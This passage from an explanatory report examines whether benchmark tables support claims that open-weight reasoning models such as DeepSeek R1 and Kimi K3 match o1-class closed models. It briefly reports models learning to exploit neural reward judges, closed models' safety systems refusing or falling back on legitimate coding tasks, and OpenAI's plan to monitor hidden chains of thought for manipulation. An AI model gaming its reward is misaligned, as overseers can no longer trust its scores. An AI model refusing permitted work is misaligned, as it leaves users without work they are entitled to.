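# Open-weight reasoning models and the claim to match o1-class systems: what benchmark scores establish

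## What o1-class reasoning models are and what it means to match one

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. The American company OpenAI started the current line of reasoning models in September 2024 with o1, a closed model that outsiders could use only as a service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with downloadable weights, and reported scores close to o1's on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Other developers have since made similar claims for their open-weight models, at first about o1 and later about its successors. Most of these claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. What the claims establish depends on how the scores were produced and what the claimant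 means by "match".

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long. This typically contains false starts and corrections as well as the steps that lead to the answer. The model then uses all of that text to compute its final answer.

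A longer chain means more computation spent on the question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, plots the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam against computation during training and, in a second graph, against computation during the test. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. A reasoning model's score therefore depends on its computation budget. OpenAI ran its September tests at the highest budget unless it stated otherwise. That December, OpenAI (2024) opened o1 to outside programmers and added a setting, `reasoning_effort`, that controls how long the model works before it answers.

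### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. It reported that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes and to switch approach when one failed, but did not explain where the rewards came from. The system card, a safety document dated December 5 (OpenAI, 2024), lists the kinds of data used to train the model: public material such as web pages and scientific literature, paywalled and specialised archives from partners, and datasets built in-house. Neither account gives the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power.

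OpenAI also withheld the chain of thought and showed ChatGPT users only a model-written summary. OpenAI gave several reasons. It hoped to monitor the raw chain for signs of problems such as attempts to manipulate the user, which required not training the model on what was acceptable to show in the chain. It did not want to show users this unfiltered text. It also cited "competitive advantage", which is especially relevant here because a rival could train its own model on the chains of thought.

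The name "o1" also refers to more than one model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, but the best scores in its announcement came from a version still in development. The full o1 followed in early December, and less than two weeks later OpenAI released a newly trained version, o1-2024-12-17, with its own table of results. Between the September and December tables, o1's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 74.4% to 79.2%, and its score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 77.3% to 75.7%. o1-preview also has two AIME scores, 44.6% in one table and 42.0% in the other. A model that scores within two or three points of "o1" may therefore be ahead of one version and behind another.

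Newer models overtook o1 long ago, and OpenAI has since deprecated it. As of December 2026, the closed models to match are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared all three in late November.

### Degrees of openness

People often call models like R1 "open source", which overstates what their developers release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish the weights from the training data and the code, and point out that many "open" releases include little beyond the weights. With the weights, an outsider can run the model on private machines, test it at any setting, read its full chain of thought and train it further. Remaking the model from scratch would also require the training data and code. If the data were open, outsiders could search it for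 benchmark questions the model may have seen in training.

A full recipe goes beyond both and includes the base model (the general-purpose model from which the reasoning training starts), the data, the rules for filtering them, the order of the training steps, the settings and the computing power. R1 falls well short of that, though it is far more open than o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the model, lists the weights and the code for running it as public. It also announces the release of the training data, but the sentence has "xxx" where the address should be. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to rebuild the model, found that DeepSeek had published neither the data nor the settings for its main training stages. The expanded version of DeepSeek's paper gives many settings, including learning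 rates and batch sizes, and reports that the reasoning training took 147,000 GPU-hours. It also describes the data in detail, but a description does not replace the dataset itself. The GPU-hours figure excludes the training of the base model, which DeepSeek had trained earlier on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### Learning from a teacher's solutions

There are two main routes to a reasoning model, and R1's developers used both. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the usual form the developer collects questions, has the teacher write out solutions with their chains of thought, throws away those with wrong answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. This last step is supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues give the quantity that it minimises, the loss, as

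$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $c$ is the teacher's written solution, and $\pi_\theta(c \mid q)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, would produce exactly that solution. Because the student generates one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss, and if it gives 0.1, the token adds about 2.30. Training changes the parameters to make the teacher's tokens more probable. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way from about 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times.

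A written solution preserves only part of what the teacher computed. Suppose the teacher gave "so" a probability of 55% at some point and "but" 40%, and the software drew "so". The text doesn't show that "but" had a 40% chance. A student would learn more from each token if it could train on all the teacher's probabilities. That requires the teacher's probability for every entry in a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, at every position in the text, and a student whose vocabulary lines up with the teacher's. A closed service normally returns the chosen words and, at best, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. With o1, even the chain of thought is missing, so anyone trying to imitate it has only the final answer and a summary.

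None of this applies to an open-weight teacher. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and record every probability. Its licence also allows people to train other models on its outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time. Whether some developers trained on text from closed rivals anyway is disputed.

### Learning from checked answers

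Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only questions whose answers a program can check, without a teacher's solutions. The model attempts a question, the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against test cases. Guo and colleagues added a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. They did not use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because in long training runs models learn to get high rewards from it without solving the problem.

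The algorithm behind R1 is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If only the first of four answers to a question is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A right answer therefore has more weight on a hard question, where few answers are right, than on an easy one. If three of the four answers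 had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

GRPO keeps updates small by capping the credit for changing an answer's probability in one update and subtracting a penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. PPO, an older method, evaluates each answer with the help of a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes fewer computing resources. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1, by reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

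If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. (Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The method can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds sometimes, so the results depend heavily on the base model. Guo and colleagues report that their early runs on two models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on AIME, whereas models with 32 billion or more improved a great deal. A different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, did improve.

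The need for a checkable answer also limits what the training can cover. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check whether they were correct. The remaining problems mostly had a number, a multiple-choice letter or a testable program as the answer, and the best-known benchmarks for reasoning models consist of similar problems.

### How answers become a score

The standard measure is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one attempt. Since each attempt involves chance, testers usually make several and average them. For a question with $k$ attempts,

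$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question for AIME and GPQA Diamond and 16 for MATH-500. The extra attempts make the estimate steadier and leave its expected value where it was.

Majority voting also uses many attempts, but it submits only the most common answer, which can change the score itself. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its errors scatter over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts. If its errors are all the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win. The effect varied by test in OpenAI's September results. Voting over 64 samples raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3% on AIME and from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, but slightly lowered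 it on the biology questions within GPQA. OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem and picked among them with a separately trained scoring function, which gave 93%. These three methods gave o1 AIME scores that differed by almost 20 points, so a rival's voted score is not comparable to o1's pass@1.

Five benchmarks come up in nearly every claim to match o1:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 problems for strong high-school students, each with a whole number as its answer.
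- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from an older collection of competition mathematics, at five levels of difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level.
- Codeforces is a programming-contest site, and testers convert a model's results on its problems into the kind of rating that human contestants have.
- SWE-bench Verified takes real faults from public software projects and requires a repair that passes the project's tests.

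The benchmarks aren't equally informative. OpenAI said in its first post on o1 that the leading models already did too well on MATH for the benchmark to distinguish them, so a tie on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a model matches o1. Codeforces ratings depend on how the tester simulates a contest. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, while DeepSeek took problems from ten second-division contests and had experts write the test cases.

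### Four meanings of "matches"

In the narrow sense, matching o1 means getting equal scores on named tests. For instance, DeepSeek's figures for R1 and o1 on the 2024 AIME differ by less than a point. For this claim to hold, testers must give both models the same questions, apply the same scoring rule and allow comparable amounts of computation, and the gap in scores must be small compared with the variation expected from chance.

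Readers tend to take "matching" to mean that the two models would also do equally well on tasks nobody has tried on them yet. Equal test scores don't support that inference if a model has trained on the questions or on close copies of them. The inference can also fail without any such leak. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was not a huge improvement on their previous model in software engineering, where they had done little reinforcement learning because the checks took too long. Close overall scores can hide differences of this sort. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

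Models can also be compared by usefulness, and whether R1 or o1 was more useful depended on the task. At launch, R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, about 27 times less than o1 at $60, and users could read its reasoning. But DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, handled structured output poorly and sometimes mixed languages. The December version of o1 could call external software, return data in a fixed format and take images as input.

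High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train to the test. They gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch, and the best two scored 65% on average. In a later round with newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

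Finally, matching o1's scores doesn't show that a developer has worked out how OpenAI trained it, though some people take a match to mean that. Different training can lead to similar scores, and models with the same starting point can end up with different ones. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning and also distilled R1 into a model of the same family and size. The distilled model did better on every benchmark compared, but a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which model had learned from a teacher. OpenAI also never published o1's training recipe, so the most an outsider can confirm is that OpenAI and DeepSeek both used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

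## The developers' own score tables

DeepSeek's main evidence that R1 matched o1 was a table in its January 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The table compares R1 with five other models, including the December version of o1, on 20 benchmarks. Developers who made similar claims in 2026 also supported them with tables, which were longer and had more footnotes.

### R1 against o1, row by row

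DeepSeek had o1 scores for ten of the 20 benchmarks. Among these ten, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, DROP tests reading comprehension on long passages, and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. LiveCodeBench consists of contest programming problems, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. All scores except the Codeforces rating are on a scale of 0 to 100.

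| Benchmark | R1 | o1 (December) | Difference | Attempts per question (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 63.4 | +2.5 | 8 |
| DROP | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 | not specified |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 | 64 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 | not specified |
| MMLU | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 | not specified |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 | 64 |
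| Aider-Polyglot | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 | not specified |
| SimpleQA | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 | not specified |
| Codeforces rating | 2029 | 2061 | −32 | 16 |

R1 led o1 on five benchmarks, all by small margins, and trailed on five, some by larger margins. Its 0.3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one or two of the 500 tasks. The claim that R1 matches o1 was fair for competition mathematics and contest programming but wrong for factual recall and code editing.

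DeepSeek worded its comparison with o1 fairly carefully. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as "on par" with o1 on mathematics, reports a similar trend in contest programming, and acknowledges that o1 did better on Aider. On MMLU and GPQA Diamond, however, the text compares R1 with DeepSeek's older V3, which R1 beat, and o1's lead appears only in the table.

The results also depended on the choice of version. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental counterpart to R1, scored 75.8 on GPQA Diamond, level with o1, but its Codeforces rating was only 1444. DeepSeek used the released R1 throughout the comparison, although quoting the best score from the model family in each row could have removed the GPQA deficit.

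DeepSeek did not run o1 itself because, its researchers said, OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. They took o1's scores from official reports and left a blank where they found none, as with all three Chinese-language tests and a Chinese mathematics olympiad. The R1 and o1 scores therefore come from different procedures. OpenAI chose its own settings for o1, while DeepSeek capped R1's answers at 32,768 tokens and tested it on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a published scaffold. A scaffold, or "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget during a test.

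An advantage of copying OpenAI's published scores for o1 is that they probably don't understate the model, because OpenAI had every incentive to show it at its best. If DeepSeek had produced the o1 scores itself, readers might have suspected it of testing o1 under unfavorable conditions.

### What developers claimed in 2026

By 2026 the developers of open-weight models were comparing them with much newer closed models, and usually named an effort setting for each. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek tested V4-Pro in its "Max" mode against Claude Opus 4.6 at "Max", GPT-5.4 at "xHigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "High". V4-Pro had the highest scores in the table on LiveCodeBench (93.5, Gemini next at 91.7) and on an in-house Codeforces test (3206, GPT-5.4 next at 3168). It was well behind Gemini on SimpleQA-Verified, 57.9 to 75.6, and behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks,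 67.9 to 75.1. DeepSeek made a more modest claim for V4-Pro than it had for R1. It said V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, both a generation older, on standard reasoning tests, but was marginally below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tests and slightly below the leading closed models at agent work.

The Chinese company Z.ai was similarly restrained in *GLM-5* (2026), which described GLM-5 as narrowing the gap to models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Z.ai compared GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* reproduces the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 scored 40.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8. The results were closer in software engineering. According to aibestat, a site that summarises benchmark results, GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 by 62.1 to 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro.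 The site also reports that GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 74.4 to 75.1 on FrontierSWE, which sets projects lasting several hours. GLM-5.2 has two effort levels, "High" and "Max", and other developers quote its scores as "max" results.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, compares K3 with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, all at maximum effort, and with GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, between Fable 5's 92.6 and Sol's 94.1. Fable 5 came first on five of the nine coding benchmarks, and Sol and K3 on two each. On these scores, K3 appears to be in the same class as its closed rivals, slightly behind the best of them.

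The boldest claim came in October with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with three effort levels. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" in coding, agent work and knowledge. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 lists further results in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 64.4 to 62.2 on OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of questions about financial documents. On BenchCAD, a 3D-modelling test, it scored 92.7 when all three models could use tools, behind Astra's 95.9 and Opus's 96.2. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) read Moonshot's table as showing a model roughly level with Opus 5.5 and Astra.

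### The choices behind the numbers

Developers choose which tests to report. Of the five benchmarks common in claims to match o1, only GPQA Diamond appears in Moonshot's table for K3. Dropping old tests is reasonable when scores are so high that they leave almost no room to compare models, as with GLM-5.2's 99.2% on the 2026 AIME. But developers also choose the replacements, some of which they built themselves. Moonshot includes an in-house coding test, Kimi Code Bench 2.0, whose tasks it presumably knows better than anyone. K3 scored 72.9 on that test and Fable 5 scored 76.9, so a developer's model doesn't always come first on an in-house test.

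Effort settings are harder to compare than their names suggest. "High" was the top label for Gemini in DeepSeek's table but is the middle of three settings for K3. DeepSeek gave V4 a context window, the text it can work with at once, of 128,000 tokens in "High" mode and 384,000 in "Max". It also wrote a separate mathematics prompt for V4-Pro's Max mode that asks for a rigorous proof along with the answer. Some tables openly compare models at different effort levels. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its open model beat GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use. Terra ran at "high", while two other closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, ran at "max" and scored higher than the open model. The result doesn't establish how the open model would compare with Terra at full effort.

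On agent tests, the choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. Hugging Face's *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results* separately records two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.2, 81.0 with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 82.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. aibestat reports that Opus 4.8 scored 85.0 with Terminus-2 and 78.9 with Claude Code. On these figures, GLM-5.2 trails by 4.0 points with Terminus-2 and leads by 3.8 with Claude Code.

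Moonshot dealt with this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by running K3 in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, and quoting each rival's best score from any scaffold, which favors the rivals. For *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean developer Upstage instead ran its model and its open-weight competitors in one in-house scaffold, with identical settings for each benchmark. Identical settings remove one source of bias, though a model may do worse in a scaffold it wasn't trained to use. Running each model in its best scaffold is closer to what a customer would get, but part of the score is then due to the scaffold. Sometimes the scaffold makes little difference. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's scaffold.

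Minor test settings matter when scores are close. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Moonshot reports 91.2 for K3 and 90.4 for Sol. Moonshot compressed K3's accumulated text whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. Without compression, K3 also scored 90.4. Z.ai discloses in its model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, that it used a tailored prompt on SWE-bench Pro and had GPT-5.5, a competing model in its table, judge the answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

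### Copied scores, refusals and blanks

Copying continued in 2026, and most tables now mix copied scores with the developer's own runs. Moonshot took its rivals' BrowseComp scores from Anthropic and OpenAI, several other scores from public leaderboards, and GLM-5.2's DeepSWE score from Z.ai. It ran other tests itself. On PostTrainBench, which asks an agent to train small language models, Moonshot copied the official scores for GLM-5.2 (34.3) and Opus 4.8 (34.1) but tested Fable 5 itself and got 41.4. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5 only 30.7, also at maximum effort. GLM-5.2 beats Fable 5 if that figure is used but loses by seven points if Moonshot's is. Moonshot used a different type of GPU from the official tests and averaged three runs, but it is unclear whether either explains the gap.

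A similar reversal occurred on FrontierSWE. In Z.ai's figures, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 75.1 to 74.4. When Moonshot recomputed the scores in July with the benchmark's official script, GLM-5.2 led by 67.3 to 66.7. The benchmark reports a "dominance" score, and the name suggests that it depends on which other models are in the comparison. If so, both results could be correct for their dates.

Closed models can also lose points when their safety systems refuse a request or trigger a "fallback", which appears to pass it to a less capable model. On SWE-Marathon, one of the two coding tests where K3 came first, Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot AI warns that this may have lowered its score. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, the safety system stopped Sol on ten of the 80 tasks, and Sol scored 64.8 overall. If those ten counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70, slightly above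 K3's 72.9 on the full set. Refusals matter to a programmer who needs the work done, so it is reasonable to count them when comparing products, but they aren't evidence that the closed model lacked the skill.

DeepSeek left some cells for two open-weight rivals empty in its V4 table because the rivals' services were too busy to respond. It skipped GPT-5.4 on tests with very long inputs because that model's service failed to answer many of DeepSeek's queries. DeepSeek re-ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tests so that all the models had the same configuration.

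The main tables also omit token use, cost and speed. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own benchmarks, recorded about 130 million output tokens from K3 across its suite, compared with a median of 63 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) draws on these measurements. Running the full suite cost $2,437 with K3, 57% less than with Fable 5 and 29% less than with Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison.

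### Selective reporting and the Llama 4 case

A reader can't tell from a table how many versions of a model the developer tried before choosing one to report. The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. DeepSeek included a screenshot of its ranking, taken days after R1's release, as evidence that people liked the model's answers. The arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their skills, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$:

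$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The votes yield only an estimate of each skill, written $\hat\beta$, which will be too high for some models and too low for others. Suppose a developer enters $N$ variants privately and publishes the best result. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out, the expected value of the maximum is higher than that of a single entry:

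$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Even when the variants are equally good, the highest estimate tends to be too high. With 27 identical copies and a typical error of 10 rating points in each estimate, it would be about 20 points too high on average.

The example uses 27 because Singh and colleagues counted that many private variants from Meta on the arena just before Meta released Llama 4, its open-weight model family, in April 2025. Google had ten in the first quarter of that year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. To measure the effect of entering several variants, they submitted two identical copies of one model. These were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlap, so the gap shows how far luck alone can move a model in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger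 model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

The arena score Meta advertised for Llama 4 was real, but it came from an experimental chat version that the public didn't have. The weights Meta released for download were those of a different version.

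The arena's operators disputed the paper, replying that every developer was welcome to submit more models, that testing more models was not unfair to other developers, and that they published scores only for released models. This answers part of the criticism, because a public rating based on fresh votes for the released model would not include the luck in its private score. But a developer with 27 variants can still choose the one voters like best, which gives it an advantage over a rival with a single entry.

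Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which enters open-weight models in the arena and so has a stake in its rules. Their findings suggest that the arena favoured closed models overall. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. These data are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

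ArenaHard is also one of the 20 benchmarks in DeepSeek's table. R1's score on it rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage of training, which rewarded helpful answers as well as correct ones. DeepSeek had built the reward model for helpfulness with ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may reflect training to score well with that kind of judge.

### What open weights let outsiders check

The best argument for trusting an open-weight developer's table is that anyone can re-run the half that covers the developer's own model, and can vary the prompt or scaffold to see whether the score changes. A developer who expects this has a reason not to inflate its numbers. Because the weights are downloadable, testers can also compare the released model with the one on the leaderboard and find a mismatch like Meta's.

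Outsiders can also check some results through an ordinary paid service. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, 字母榜 reported that Artificial Analysis had already run Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself and got 67%, slightly above Moonshot's 65.7%. The commentator Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore went too far in objecting that nobody outside the company could check the results until the weights came out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on its combined index, and Willison lists Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 53, so the outside results broadly support Moonshot's claim. Moonshot has since posted the weights at *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so people can keep a fixed copy even if the company changes or withdraws the model behind its service.

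Few people can take full advantage of this, because K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at four bits each, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory before the model processes any text. Even with the weights, outsiders can't rerun an in-house benchmark unless the developer releases the questions. They can test the closed models in the table only through the owners' services, with whatever effort levels, fallbacks and refusals the owners have built in, and only while the owners keep the models available.

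## Re-running the benchmarks: chance, settings and prompts

In spring 2025 two groups of researchers re-ran open-weight reasoning models to see whether the published scores held up. They concentrated on the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and on versions of them that other developers had trained further. These models fit on one or two GPUs, so a laboratory with a modest budget can run them dozens of times. DeepSeek's scores mostly held up, but many of the gains other developers had reported did not.

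### How much identical runs differ

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 questions from that year's two exams), AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier competition) and MATH-500. They ran each model 20 times on each test, changing only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC.

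The tests are short, so one question is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The paper describes 5 to 15 points as the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average. Its results table mostly gives 3 to 8 points for AIME 2024, so the higher figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran four of DeepSeek's distilled models 64 times each on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and published the individual runs in *Evaluation is All You Need*. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got between 6 and 13 of the 30 questions right (20.0% to 43.3%) and averaged 31.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model ranged from 60.0% to 83.3% and averaged 71.8%. A developer who ran the larger model once could honestly have reported any score in that range.

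Another experiment ran each question 16 times with the same seed and repeated this for 16 seeds. With its best seed, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on AIME 2024, above the 32-billion-parameter model's best of 75.0%. The 16 attempts did little to average out chance, because a model with the same seed tends to write the same answer again. The smallest model's score stopped changing after one or two attempts in all 48 combinations of seed and test. Reporting "16 attempts" is therefore informative only if the attempts used different seeds.

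Developers used widely different settings to test their models. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the AIME 2024 settings for 21 open-weight models. DeepSeek made 64 attempts per question, while the developers of three other models made only one.

### What 30 questions can show

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of one run, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

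$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an 80% score on 30 questions is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or about 7.3 points. If two such scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, about 10.3 points. R1's lead over o1 on AIME 2024 was 0.6 points, less than a fifth of one question.

DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, which removes only part of this error. A score varies for two reasons: the model may answer the same question differently next time, and another set of 30 questions might have suited it better or worse. With $k$ attempts per question,

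$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_q) + \frac{\text{E}[p_q(1-p_q)]}{k}\right)$$

where $p_q$ is the model's chance of getting question $q$ right. The second term shrinks as the attempts increase, but the first depends only on the questions. In the extreme case of a model that always gets the same 24 questions right and the same 6 wrong, every run gives 80%, and the standard error is still 7.3 points after a thousand runs.

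We can use the 64 published runs of the 32-billion-parameter model to separate the error due to variation between runs from the error due to the choice of questions. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs is 5.3 points. The formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 8.2 points, which leaves about 6.2 points for the choice of questions. Averaging 64 runs cuts the error from variation between runs to 0.7 points, but the total only falls to 6.3.

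For a claim about only these 30 questions, the error from the choice of questions is irrelevant, but two models that varied as much as this one would still typically differ by about 0.9 points after 64 attempts each, which is more than R1's lead. For a claim about competition mathematics in general, the error of around 6 points applies. Sampling error also weakens some of the evidence against R1. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, o1's 4.2-point lead is about one standard error for two independent single runs.

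Zhu and colleagues propose a formula for choosing the number of attempts so that the average is within one point of its long-run value with 90% confidence. This takes 73 to 116 attempts on AIME 2024, depending on the model, and 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond. The formula is better than picking 16 or 64 by habit, but the resulting ±1 margin covers only the variation between runs and can't be used to predict how the model would do on next year's exam.

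Testers can measure the difference between two models more precisely by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 390, a difference of 2 points. If testers treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points. But suppose both models were right on 380 questions and both wrong on 90, so A alone was right on 20 and B alone on 10. Only those 30 disagreements bear on which model is better, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points. A's lead is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, but developers' tables normally give only the totals.

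To detect a 2-point difference near 80% accuracy reliably takes a much longer test. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, two independent results need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

questions for each model. At 30 questions a year, that is about 210 years of AIME. If the models disagreed on only 6% of questions, as in the example, a question-by-question comparison would need about 1,200. A single run on 30 questions can reliably reveal only a gap of around 30 points.

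### Temperature, prompts and hardware

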